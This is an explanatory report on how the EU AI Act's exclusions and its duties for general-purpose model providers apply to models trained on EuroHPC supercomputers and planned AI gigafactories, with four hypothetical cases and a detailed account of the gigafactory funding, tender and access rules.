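# How the EU AI Act's research and national-security exclusions apply to general-purpose models trained on EuroHPC supercomputers and AI gigafactories

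## The Act's rules for general-purpose models and Europe's public supercomputers

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules have taken effect in stages since then. Most of these rules concern products and services that use AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models that power chatbots and coding assistants, and puts duties on whoever places them on the EU market. The Act excludes some scientific research, and national security remains a matter for the member states.

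The EU also co-funds supercomputers across Europe on which people can train such models. It controls part of their computing time and is planning much larger sites for AI. A university, start-up or ministry could therefore train a general-purpose model on these machines, and would have to work out whether the EU's AI rules apply to that model.

Whether the Act's rules apply to a model trained on a public supercomputer depends on how much computation went into it, who developed it and under whose name, whether it reached the market, and what it is for. Public funding neither brings a model under the Act nor exempts it. The Act's definition of a provider covers public authorities and agencies as well as companies, whether or not they charge for the model, and none of the exclusions depends on who owns the computer.

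### Systems and models

The Act regulates both AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, text or decisions, that can affect the world around it. A model is the trained component inside a system. For example, a chatbot on a website is a system, and the language model that generates its replies is the model. Other companies may build the same model into a translation service or a legal search tool, each of which is a separate system.

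The legal triggers differ too. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act's opening chapter as amended in July 2026, defines placing on the market as first making a system or model available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Putting into service applies only to systems and means supplying one for first use in the EU, including the supplier's own use.

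A bank that builds a credit-scoring tool and runs it only in its own branches has put a system into service, which makes it a provider with a provider's duties. Under the Act's definitions, a laboratory that trains a language model and keeps it in-house has done nothing equivalent. A lawyer might still argue that some internal uses amount to placing a model on the market, but the definitions don't explicitly include such uses.

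The exclusions roughly follow the same split. The three that matter most for publicly trained models are the research exclusion in Article 2(6), the pre-market exclusion in Article 2(8) and the security exclusion in Article 2(3). The table also includes two neighbouring provisions that readers often confuse with them.

| Provision | What falls outside | Names systems? | Names models? |
|---|---|---|---|
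| Article 2(3), on member states' competence | Areas beyond EU law; national-security competence stays untouched | No | No |
| Article 2(3), on purpose | Exclusively military, defence or national-security uses | Yes | No |
| Article 2(6) | Development and service solely for scientific research and development | Yes | Yes |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before market or service | Yes | Yes |
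| Article 2(12) | Free and open-source releases, with exceptions | Yes | No |
| Article 3(63), a definition | Models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market | No | Yes |

The Act's exclusions are hard to apply to models. The military and defence exclusion in Article 2(3) covers AI systems but does not mention models. A ministry with its own model would probably rely instead on the broader sentence that protects member states' competence over national security. The research exclusion does mention models, but it covers only those "specifically developed and put into service" for science, and the Act defines "putting into service" only for AI systems. Either the drafters used the phrase loosely or the exclusion fits models poorly.

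Article 2(12) excludes open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions or the transparency rules. This exclusion does not cover models. A team that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets a smaller exemption under Article 53.

### Two tiers of model

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream systems. Because these criteria are hard to measure, the Commission's guidelines, summarised in its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The 10^23 threshold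 is the Commission's interpretation of the definition, not part of it. According to Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a smaller variant still counts if its developer produced it from a larger model that met the test.

The upper tier consists of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The statutory definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale along the value chain.

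According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model can enter this tier in two ways. It may have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Or the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to judge from outside, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model.

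A provider above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by showing, from what the model can do, that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge reported. The Commission can also move the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission lists the threshold as under review, but the figure in Article 51 is still 10^25. Raising it would remove the presumption for models just above the current threshold, which could matter a good deal to a public laboratory that has done one large training run.

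### The duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties, set out on the European Commission's *Article 53* page:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build the model into their systems enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
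- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights-holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

Open-source developers are exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and to give information to downstream providers if they release the model under a licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute it, and publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A university group may find these two duties harder to meet, since both require a clear account of where the training text came from. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

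Article 55 adds further duties for the upper tier. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. It must also track and report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattack, and assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. These include risks that, in the words of RGPD's *Article 55*, "may stem from the development" of the model, as well as risks from its release or use.

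That reference to development and the notification duty both fit awkwardly with an exclusion for everything that happens before release. According to the European Commission's help desk for the Act, providers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and a developer may know this well before it has anything to release. *Recital 97*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but also that the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override one.

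Providers can demonstrate compliance through a voluntary code of practice drafted by independent experts. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are relevant to every provider, and its chapter on safety and security only to those in the upper tier. A provider that does not sign the code and has no harmonised standard to follow must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. According to the Commission, most of the relevant upper-tier providers have signed. The code may appeal to a consortium of universities with no compliance department because it saves them from devising their own means of compliance.

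### The timetable, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

The Act's scope and definitions, including the exclusions, have applied since 2 February 2025, and the duties for model providers since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine those providers took effect a year later, on 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that Article 113 does not include Article 101, which covers the fines, or the section of Chapter IX on investigations among the provisions that apply early, so both took effect on the Act's general start date.

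From that day the Commission could demand information, test models and, as a last resort, impose fines or order a model off the market. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those in the upper tier, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, described the approach before August as very cooperative.

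A provider that placed a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Two groups could therefore train similar models on the same supercomputer and face different deadlines. A group that released its model in June 2025 would have until August 2027 to prepare the documentation and training summary that a group releasing in September 2025 needed at release.

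The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. The regulation is best known for delaying the main rules for high-risk AI systems, originally due in August 2026 or a year later, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It did not change the three dates for general-purpose models, the definition of such a model, the 10^25 presumption or the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It amended Article 2 but left the research, pre-market and security exclusions unchanged.

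The changes that affect models are smaller. The Commission can no longer approve the code of practice by implementing act. Instead, it assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result. The EU's legislators considered formal approval unnecessary because the code has limited legal effect and creates no presumption of conformity. The Commission already had exclusive competence over general-purpose models. The AI Office now also has exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. A start-up that trains a model and sells a chatbot built on it will therefore usually have one supervisor for both. The amended Act also requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources for enforcement, subject to the EU's budget procedure.

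### The public machines

The EU and participating states fund and share supercomputers, such as LUMI in Finland and JUPITER in Germany, through an EU body called the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. In return for its contribution, the EU controls a share of each machine's computing time, known as Union access time. An AI factory is a EuroHPC supercomputer site with AI-optimised capacity and support services for AI developers. An AI gigafactory is a planned, much larger public-private facility for training and running very large models.

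### Four cases

Four hypothetical cases show where the rules are hard to apply. They differ in the model's size, who trains it, and whether anyone outside the organisation receives it.

Case A is a consortium of universities that trains a language model with 30 billion parameters, or weights, on a EuroHPC machine and publishes the weights for anyone to download free. The researchers regard the whole project as science, but a company can download the model and build a product on it. It is unclear whether a free release by universities takes place in the course of a commercial activity, and whether the model still has a research purpose once it is published. The parameter count alone also doesn't determine the model's tier, because training compute depends on the amount of training text too.

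In Case B, a start-up receives Union access time free of charge, trains a model using more than 10^25 operations and releases it openly under its own name. Because the start-up is a business and the model is its product, it has a weaker claim to the research exclusion than the universities do. It is unclear whether a grant of free computing time would cover a training run of that size, and whether the public body that supplied the machine shares any responsibility for the model.

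In Case C, a defence ministry has a general-purpose model trained for it on rented gigafactory capacity and keeps the model for its own use, without selling or publishing it. The first question is whether the facility's terms allow defence work at all. If they do, the ministry still faces two issues under the AI Act. The national-security exclusion refers to AI systems, whereas the ministry has a model, and the definition of provider includes a public authority that has a model developed for it.

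In Case D, a public laboratory trains a model on public compute using more than 10^25 operations and uses it only for internal research. No outsider gets the weights or access to the model. This is the purest research of the four cases, but the Act presumes that a model trained with this much compute has high-impact capabilities. The laboratory can cite in its favour the research exclusion, the pre-market exclusion and the exception in the definition of a general-purpose model. The arguments against it are the duty to notify the Commission during development and the statement in Recital 97 that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

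## The InvestAI gigafactory plan and how far it has come

In Case C, a defence ministry rents capacity at an AI gigafactory, which no ministry can do yet. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is still waiting for bids from the consortia that want to build these sites, so nobody has trained a model at a gigafactory selected under its call. Anyone training on EU-funded compute has to use the existing machines. EuroHPC JU has deployed 12 supercomputers and is overseeing the creation of 19 AI factories, according to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

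### From announcement to regulation

The Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, an initiative with a target of €200 billion in public and private investment in AI. A €20 billion InvestAI fund would cover about a third of each site's capital costs, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation. The financial news site BeBeez described a plan for three to five sites, each with 100,000 AI chips.

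On 9 April 2025 the Commission launched the AI Continent Action Plan, its strategy for making the EU a global leader in AI. One of the plan's core aims was to expand Europe's infrastructure for training advanced models beyond the AI factories, according to the preamble to *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which later gave the gigafactories a legal basis. The preamble describes even the most advanced AI factories as suited mainly to "middle-range" models.

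BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025) reported that a preliminary round of expressions of interest drew 76 responses before closing on 20 June 2025. They came from data-centre operators, telecoms and power companies, and technology firms and investors from Europe and beyond. PYMNTS's *European Commission Reports 'Very High Momentum and Interest' in AI Infrastructure* quotes the Commission as saying that the number went well beyond its expectations. Vienna, Prague and the Spanish town of Móra la Nova all wanted to host a site. The responses did not commit anyone to finance one.

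The Joint Undertaking needed new powers to support projects of this size, and the Commission proposed them on 15 July 2025. A draft from 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), came with a note on what national governments had changed. They wanted the Joint Undertaking and the member states to buy computing time together. They also allowed a gigafactory to span several sites or countries, as long as one site reached full size, and tightened the limits on participants from countries outside the Joint Undertaking. The note still described facilities costing €3–5 billion each, with more than 100,000 advanced chips, compared with 25,000 in the largest AI factory.

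The Council adopted the regulation on 16 January 2026, after consulting the European Parliament. It took effect on 20 January, the day after publication. The Council dropped the 20-day wait in the November draft so that governments could commit national money sooner. Some of that money would come from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, and governments had to transfer it to the Joint Undertaking by 31 August 2026.

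### Who pays and who owns

Regulation 2026/150 defines a gigafactory by its ability to handle the whole life of very large AI models, from development to large-scale inference, which means running a trained model for many users. The definition sets no minimum number of chips. A recital mentions at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories have, and the Joint Undertaking later made this a condition of its call.

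The EU can contribute up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and one or more participating states must at least match its contribution. The consortium that builds the site pays the rest, along with all the operating costs. If the computing infrastructure cost €3 billion, for example, the EU could contribute up to €510 million. If it contributed that much and the states matched it exactly, the consortium would have to pay the remaining €1.98 billion, plus the cost of the building, electricity and staff.

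For the AI factories, by contrast, the EU and national governments split the funding of public supercomputer centres equally. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, therefore sees the gigafactories as closer to a public subsidy for private enterprise. But the EU and the states receive computing time in proportion to what they pay, so whether the arrangement is a subsidy depends largely on the price of that time.

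The EU can contribute in one of two ways. One is part-ownership, in which the Joint Undertaking owns a corresponding part of the computing infrastructure for at least five years from the start of operations. If the consortium later takes over that part, it owes the EU computing time equal in value to what the hardware is still worth. If the hardware is due to be decommissioned instead, the consortium pays for the decommissioning.

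Under a guaranteed purchase, the EU commits to buying computing time worth up to the same 17%. This commitment also lasts at least five years, but the EU owns none of the hardware.

Under either form, a public governance body of representatives from the Commission and the funding states oversees the site. The consortium manages daily operations but needs this body's approval for a major change of ownership, control or strategic purpose. It also needs approval for any access agreement with a non-EU organisation that might raise concerns about EU security or autonomy. The Joint Undertaking's governing board decides who may use the EU's share of computing time, with specific rules for security projects.

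The regulation amends only the law that established the Joint Undertaking and leaves the AI Act as it was.

### The 2026 call

The Joint Undertaking and 18 member states opened the call for tenders on 30 July 2026. The Commission hoped for up to seven sites and about €30 billion of investment. According to DW (2026), €10 billion of this would come from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. The InvestAI fund announced in 2025 was also €20 billion, but it was to be an EU fund, separate from the money the Commission hopes companies will invest.

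Most of the public money is not yet certain either. In EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the EU commits up to €1 billion from its current long-term budget, which ends in 2027. It may add around €4 billion later, depending on the 2028–2034 budget and the creation of a successor to the Joint Undertaking. If the states match the first €1 billion, firm public funding will be about €2 billion, or 7% of the hoped-for total.

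The Joint Undertaking chose to guarantee purchases from the gigafactories rather than own part of them. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critical assessment by a digital-policy think tank, explains that investors must finance the site upfront but are guaranteed part of their future revenue. Public payments start only once the site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate, and they continue for five years.

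The call covers two sizes of gigafactory, and each would grow in two phases. The Joint Undertaking measures capacity in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum capacity at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum capacity after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
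| Possible EU money for expansion, per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Current deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

The figures of 25,000 and 40,000 chips are therefore minimums for the first phase, not for a finished gigafactory. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that every site would have at least 100,000 chips, but that minimum applies only to the three large sites after they expand.

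The Joint Undertaking estimates that JUPITER, its benchmark for the most powerful AI factory, has a capacity of about 24,000 H100-equivalents. A medium gigafactory could open with roughly JUPITER's capacity, and a large one with about 1.7 times as much. They would reach three to four times JUPITER's capacity only after an expansion, and the EU has not yet secured its share of the funding for it. Bidders must still submit a binding roadmap for that expansion. They may build more than the minimum, but the EU will not contribute more if they do.

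The original target of more than 100,000 chips has also become easier to meet. An early EuroHPC JU presentation described sites with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors and did not convert that figure into H100-equivalents. Under the 2026 terms, a newer chip with the performance of several H100s counts as several. With the latest hardware, which the Joint Undertaking expects bidders to install, a large site could reach 100,000 H100-equivalents using far fewer than 100,000 chips.

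The capacity figures come from the July text. In November, Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission was now demanding more powerful chips, which would push bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive products.

The EU also limits its contribution to each site to the fixed amount in the table or 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure, whichever is lower. For a medium site in its first phase, the fixed amount is €100 million, so the EU's share falls below 17% if the infrastructure costs more than about €590 million.

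Under the first contract, half of the computing time that public authorities buy at medium sites, and 40% at large sites, will go to ready-made AI services, such as access to models the site already hosts. These services are mainly for public administrations and smaller companies. The rest of the time is for users who want to develop, train or adapt their own models. The Joint Undertaking can change this split in later contracts.

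A start-up like the one in Case B might need a large part of the machine at once for a training run. If the public authorities ask for an undivided block of capacity, the tender requires the consortium only to make its best efforts to provide one. The consortium must fit that block around its commercial customers' work.

### A moving deadline

The timetable has slipped repeatedly. In January 2026, the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe's AI and quantum capabilities* (2026) listed the call for bids as planned for the first quarter. Guidance from EuroHPC JU gave February or later. The call opened at the end of July, with bids due on 12 November.

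The first extension moved the deadline to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that no bids had arrived. There had been 76 expressions of interest in 2025, but the lack of bids did not prove that interest had gone, because a bid requires detailed financing and technical plans and bidders still had six weeks left.

The two sizes of gigafactory then got separate deadlines. On 5 November, the Joint Undertaking gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says this was because member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. Regulation 2026/150 required a state to commit its share for a site on its territory before the call opened, so some governments had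 probably not yet committed all the money that bidders needed.

In late November, the deadline for the large sites moved from 3 December to 30 December. The extension was meant to give bidders more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). One group planning to bid for a large site brings together the Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing.

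The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) says construction will start in 2027. The schedule looks tight for the medium sites, because the Joint Undertaking will not begin evaluating those bids until February.

A consortium has up to 18 months after signing its contract to get the first phase running. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target for operation. A contract signed in January 2027 would fit that date, but a site whose contract was signed in June 2027 could open as late as December 2028. The expansion would take up to another 12 months once the EU had found the extra money, which it cannot award before 2028.

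A developer is therefore unlikely to finish training a large model at one of these sites before the second half of 2028. By then, the Commission's power to fine model providers will have been in force for about two years, and the extra time for providers of older models to comply will have run out.

### The dispute over anchor customers

An anchor customer is a large buyer whose early commitment makes a project easier to finance. Public authorities will be anchor customers at each gigafactory, but the consortium will also need customers for the capacity the authorities don't buy. The tender allows hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to become anchor customers too. They may operate their rented capacity themselves, and the services they sell from it may be exempt from the tender's sovereignty conditions, such as the requirement to keep data in the EU. The AI Act still applies to any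 provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

In March, before the call opened, the European AI Forum (2026), which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, warned that Europe could spend billions deepening its dependence if non-European hyperscalers dominated the consortia or ended up with the publicly funded capacity. Open Future made a related criticism of the final terms, arguing that the companies with enough demand to make a gigafactory profitable will probably include those whose dominance in Europe the project is supposed to reduce. It cited a Commission impact assessment, according to which data-centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google because those contracts bring a faster return on investment.

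Other doubts concern European demand. The Bertelsmann Stiftung argued in 2025 that the Commission seemed to treat a shortage of compute as the main obstacle to European AI, and paid too little attention to who would use the new sites. It proposed an anchor-customer model, among other measures. Open Future also questioned whether European companies and researchers would need computing infrastructure of this kind and scale. If European demand is weak, the gigafactories will depend even more on the foreign cloud companies that worry the critics.

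The Commission's first argument for the gigafactories is Europe's gap in computing power. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, quoted by Quartz (2026), called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe". The Commission expects the gigafactories and AI factories together to more than double the EU's AI computing capacity. The EU relies on other countries for over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

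Cost is the main argument for involving private investors and foreign customers. The Joint Undertaking estimates that each site will cost at least €4–5 billion, far more than the public authorities plan to contribute. A guaranteed public purchase reduces the investors' risk, and contracts with cloud companies can help a site open sooner and cover its costs in the first phase. Bidders that start with only a few large customers must present a plan with deadlines for bringing in more users from the European AI sector.

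The tender also includes safeguards against foreign control. A company or public body under EU control must lead each project, and its staff or those of the site's EU-based host must run the critical systems from within the EU. The site must screen all its users, including the customers of any hyperscaler that rents capacity there. Bidders should have a European software stack running within four years of the site's opening. Europe will still depend heavily on American suppliers for chips, however, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia obtain them.

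These safeguards respond better to the fear that a foreign company might control a gigafactory than to the fear that foreign companies will use most of its capacity. A consortium can promise to find more European customers, but if they don't come, it still has to fill the site and pay its costs.

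## Who may use public compute, and whether defence work is allowed on it

Anyone who plans to train a model on a publicly funded machine should first read the terms for the computing time. These can differ within one machine because the EU controls part of the time and the host country another part. At a gigafactory, the consortium will sell whatever time the public authorities don't buy.

### Time on the existing machines

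Article 16 of Regulation 2021/1173, which established the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, sets the basic rule. EuroHPC machines are open to public and private users, but must be used primarily for research and innovation under public funding programmes, for public-sector applications, or for private innovation by small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), start-ups and scale-ups. The Council of the European Union added start-ups and scale-ups in January 2026. Machines built to industrial standards do not have to prioritise these uses.

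The rule covers "private innovation", so a start-up that trains a model to sell it can qualify, just as a physics department can.

The regulation's 2021 text ties the EU's share of each machine's computing time to what the EU paid, up to 50% on the largest machines and 35% on mid-range ones. The host country, or group of countries, gets the rest. The Joint Undertaking's governing board sets access rights only for the EU's share, so a university might find different conditions in a national call for the same machine.

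The EU's share of computing time is free for public-sector users, SMEs doing private innovation, and companies working on research projects with funding from certain EU programmes. Open-science rules require most users to share what they learn, but SMEs doing private innovation don't have to. Companies can also pay market prices for commercial use, which may take up to 20% of the EU's time on each machine.

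A company developing a model would normally apply through an AI factory. Up to 30% of the EU's share is available for industrial innovation in AI, according to Adra (2025), a European association for AI, data and robotics. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* lists three access routes, and its *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* gives the limits for the middle one, the fast lane. IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), from the Czech national supercomputing centre, describes another route for researchers and companies in EU-funded programmes. Computing time is usually measured in GPU hours, each being one hour's use of one graphics processor.

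| Access mode | Intended users | Size and duration |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | SMEs, start-ups and beginners | Small tests, with access within two working days |
| Fast Lane | SMEs and start-ups familiar with supercomputers | Up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months |
| Large Scale | Developers of large AI models and applications | More than 50,000 GPU hours over at most a year |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Researchers and companies in EU-funded programmes | 20,000 to 90,000 node hours over six months |

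A node is a unit containing several processors. On a machine with four GPUs per node, 90,000 node hours equal 360,000 GPU hours. Scientists with larger projects can apply for Extreme Scale access, which has two deadlines a year.

Large Scale allocations can be more than ten times that size. Granted AI, a grant-search service that reproduces the Joint Undertaking's guidance, lists a maximum of 4,644,864 GPU hours per proposal on MareNostrum 5, a EuroHPC machine in Spain, and no more than 339,000 in any month. The guidance gives 12 months as the minimum duration of such a project, but using the full allocation at that monthly rate would take almost 14. Large Scale access lasts at most a year, so the practical limit is about 4.1 million GPU hours, equivalent to running about 460 GPUs continuously for a year.

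### The competition for open frontier models

European projects that develop open frontier models can compete for more computing time. Article 12b, which the Council added to the regulation in January 2026, allows the Joint Undertaking to give them free Union access time at AI factories and gigafactories (paragraph 11, numbered 6d in the draft). The Joint Undertaking must choose the projects through an EU-wide competition, and their models must be widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. Member states may contribute extra time.

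The Commission and the Joint Undertaking launched a competition of this kind, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, on 13 February 2026, less than a month after Article 12b took effect. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) describes the prize as up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year. The single winner would use it to train a general-purpose model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters. The organisers favoured efficient designs such as mixture-of-experts, which use only part of the model to process each piece of text.

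A 2.5% share of JUPITER's capacity for a year would be roughly 5.3 million H100-equivalent chip-hours. The full prize could be larger because it is a share of all the EuroHPC machines.

A company had to lead each project in the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, and participating companies had to be established in the EU and under EU control, though universities could join them. Applicants needed a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters and expertise in all the EU's official languages, according to *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* from CINECA, the Italian supercomputing centre. The winning model would have open weights and an open architecture, and would have to align fully with the AI Act. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* also lists a commitment to comply with the Act as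 an eligibility criterion.

In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, as the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, 2026). EUROPA will use existing EuroHPC machines to train an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages.

An earlier competition, which closed to applicants in February 2024, offered smaller prizes. CINECA advertised 2 million GPU hours per project on Leonardo, a EuroHPC machine in Italy, and up to €250,000 in cash. According to LUMI, four start-ups won from 94 proposals and shared 8 million GPU hours on LUMI and Leonardo. The organisers expected each winner either to release its model under an open licence for non-commercial use or to publish its research findings, so a winner that published could have kept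 its model private. EUROPA, by contrast, has to make its model openly available, including to businesses.

### Three kinds of time at a gigafactory

A gigafactory's computing time will be split among the EU, the participating states and the consortium's commercial customers. The EU's share is for users in member states and in other countries associated with certain EU programmes. It is free for public bodies and for private innovation by SMEs and scale-ups. Larger companies also get it free for research and innovation projects with funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, or from the EU's digital and infrastructure programmes. Some capacity must be reserved for EU-funded research. If one type of user gets far more time than demand justifies, the governing board must correct the imbalance.

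The board also writes separate access rules for projects it considers strategic for the EU and for projects related to security. Article 12b defines neither category, which gives the board considerable discretion. A language model for public administrations could plausibly count as strategic, and a model that detects cyberattacks as security-related.

Under the current tender, the EU and the states will buy managed services rather than bare chip-hours. The services for people who train their own models will include ready-made development software, but expert teams can also get more direct access to the hardware and install their own software.

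The rules on free access apply to the EU's share of computing time, not the states' shares. Each state that helps pay for a gigafactory signs an agreement with the Joint Undertaking that sets how much time the state gets, when it gets it, and the payment and reporting terms. The state may then give some of that time to the EU, which must use it mainly for start-ups and SMEs. A national programme could therefore be more generous than the EU's or much narrower, depending on what the government wants from its investment.

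Customers of the commercial capacity don't need a research project or a public purpose. They sign a contract with the consortium, or with a cloud company that has rented part of the site. Open Future noted that bidders have to show they can attract such customers, for example with letters of intent or advance contracts. A large company might therefore train a model in a gigafactory without receiving any public computing time, so readers could infer little about a model's purpose or funding just from where it was trained.

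The site's public governance body monitors the types of users and how well the operator screens them. Screening can keep out a customer that poses a security risk, but it doesn't cover whether the customer's model complies with the AI Act.

### Whether defence work may run on these machines

Until January 2026, Article 16 required the use of EuroHPC supercomputers to "focus on civilian applications", which gave those applications priority without completely banning other uses. Article 17 also required the Joint Undertaking's executive director to grant direct access, at the Union's request, in cases the Union considered essential for its security and defence.

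The Council's January amendment removed the civilian focus from Article 16 and kept the reference to direct access. The remaining priorities favour research, public-sector applications and innovation by smaller companies. A defence ministry could argue that its project is a public-sector application, but it would also have to meet the conditions of the particular access call.

A project's funding rules can be stricter than the access rules of the computer it uses. Research and innovation activities under Horizon Europe must focus exclusively on civil applications. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2025) kept that general rule in December 2025 but made exceptions for the European Innovation Council (EIC) Accelerator, which finances start-ups and other small companies. The Accelerator may now support innovations with potential dual-use (civilian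 and military) applications, provided that they advance civilian use. Its scheme for investing in growing companies may also support critical defence technologies.

A university with an ordinary Horizon Europe grant must therefore keep the funded project civil, whichever computer it uses. EUROPA probably faces the same limit, because Horizon Europe funds AI-BOOST, the project that ran the Frontier AI Grand Challenge.

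The EIC exception may also give dual-use companies a quicker route to public compute. Under the AI factory access policy that Adra described in June 2025, applications based on EIC Accelerator challenge awards passed without further evaluation and had priority. If the policy hasn't changed, a company that wins an award for a dual-use product could get computing time this way.

The EU's digital programmes have opened up much further to defence work. The December 2025 regulation made support for dual-use projects an objective of the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology and infrastructure. It also added deploying and operating AI factories and gigafactories to the programme's tasks, and included defence among the public-interest sectors that the programme can help to use supercomputing and AI. Its preamble describes gigafactories as future "key infrastructure" for expanding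 the use of AI in defence technologies.

This wider access may come with restrictions on foreign participation. For dual-use calls under Digital Europe, the Commission can exclude companies controlled by non-EU countries for security reasons. It can apply the same limits to the use of any capacity built under such a call. A start-up with American owners might therefore be eligible for a civilian allocation but not a dual-use one.

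The gigafactory tender contains the clearest provision on defence. EuroHPC JU lists "defence-related research" as an example of a sensitive workload that a site might run. For such workloads, the consortium must provide stronger physical security and cybersecurity, in line with NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, but it does not have to be able to process or store formally classified information.

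A defence ministry can therefore probably rent gigafactory capacity for the model in Case C, but perhaps not at every site. If the training data is classified, the ministry will need a consortium that exceeds the tender's minimum requirements. The tender refers to research and simulations but does not expressly cover the use of a finished model in military operations. Its general description of the sites as suitable for dual-use applications may be broad enough to include that use, but the ministry would want explicit permission in its contract.

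The ministry could buy commercial capacity or ask its government for part of the national share. It could also apply for Union access time, which is free for public bodies, although the board's rules for security projects might add conditions.

### Whether users must promise to comply with the AI Act

Article 12b does not make compliance with the AI Act a condition of access. The January 2026 amendment mentions the Act only in a recital that describes its general aims. When the Commission announced the amendment, it promised that the gigafactories would provide computing power while ensuring compliance with "AI governance frameworks", but that press statement has no legal force of its own.

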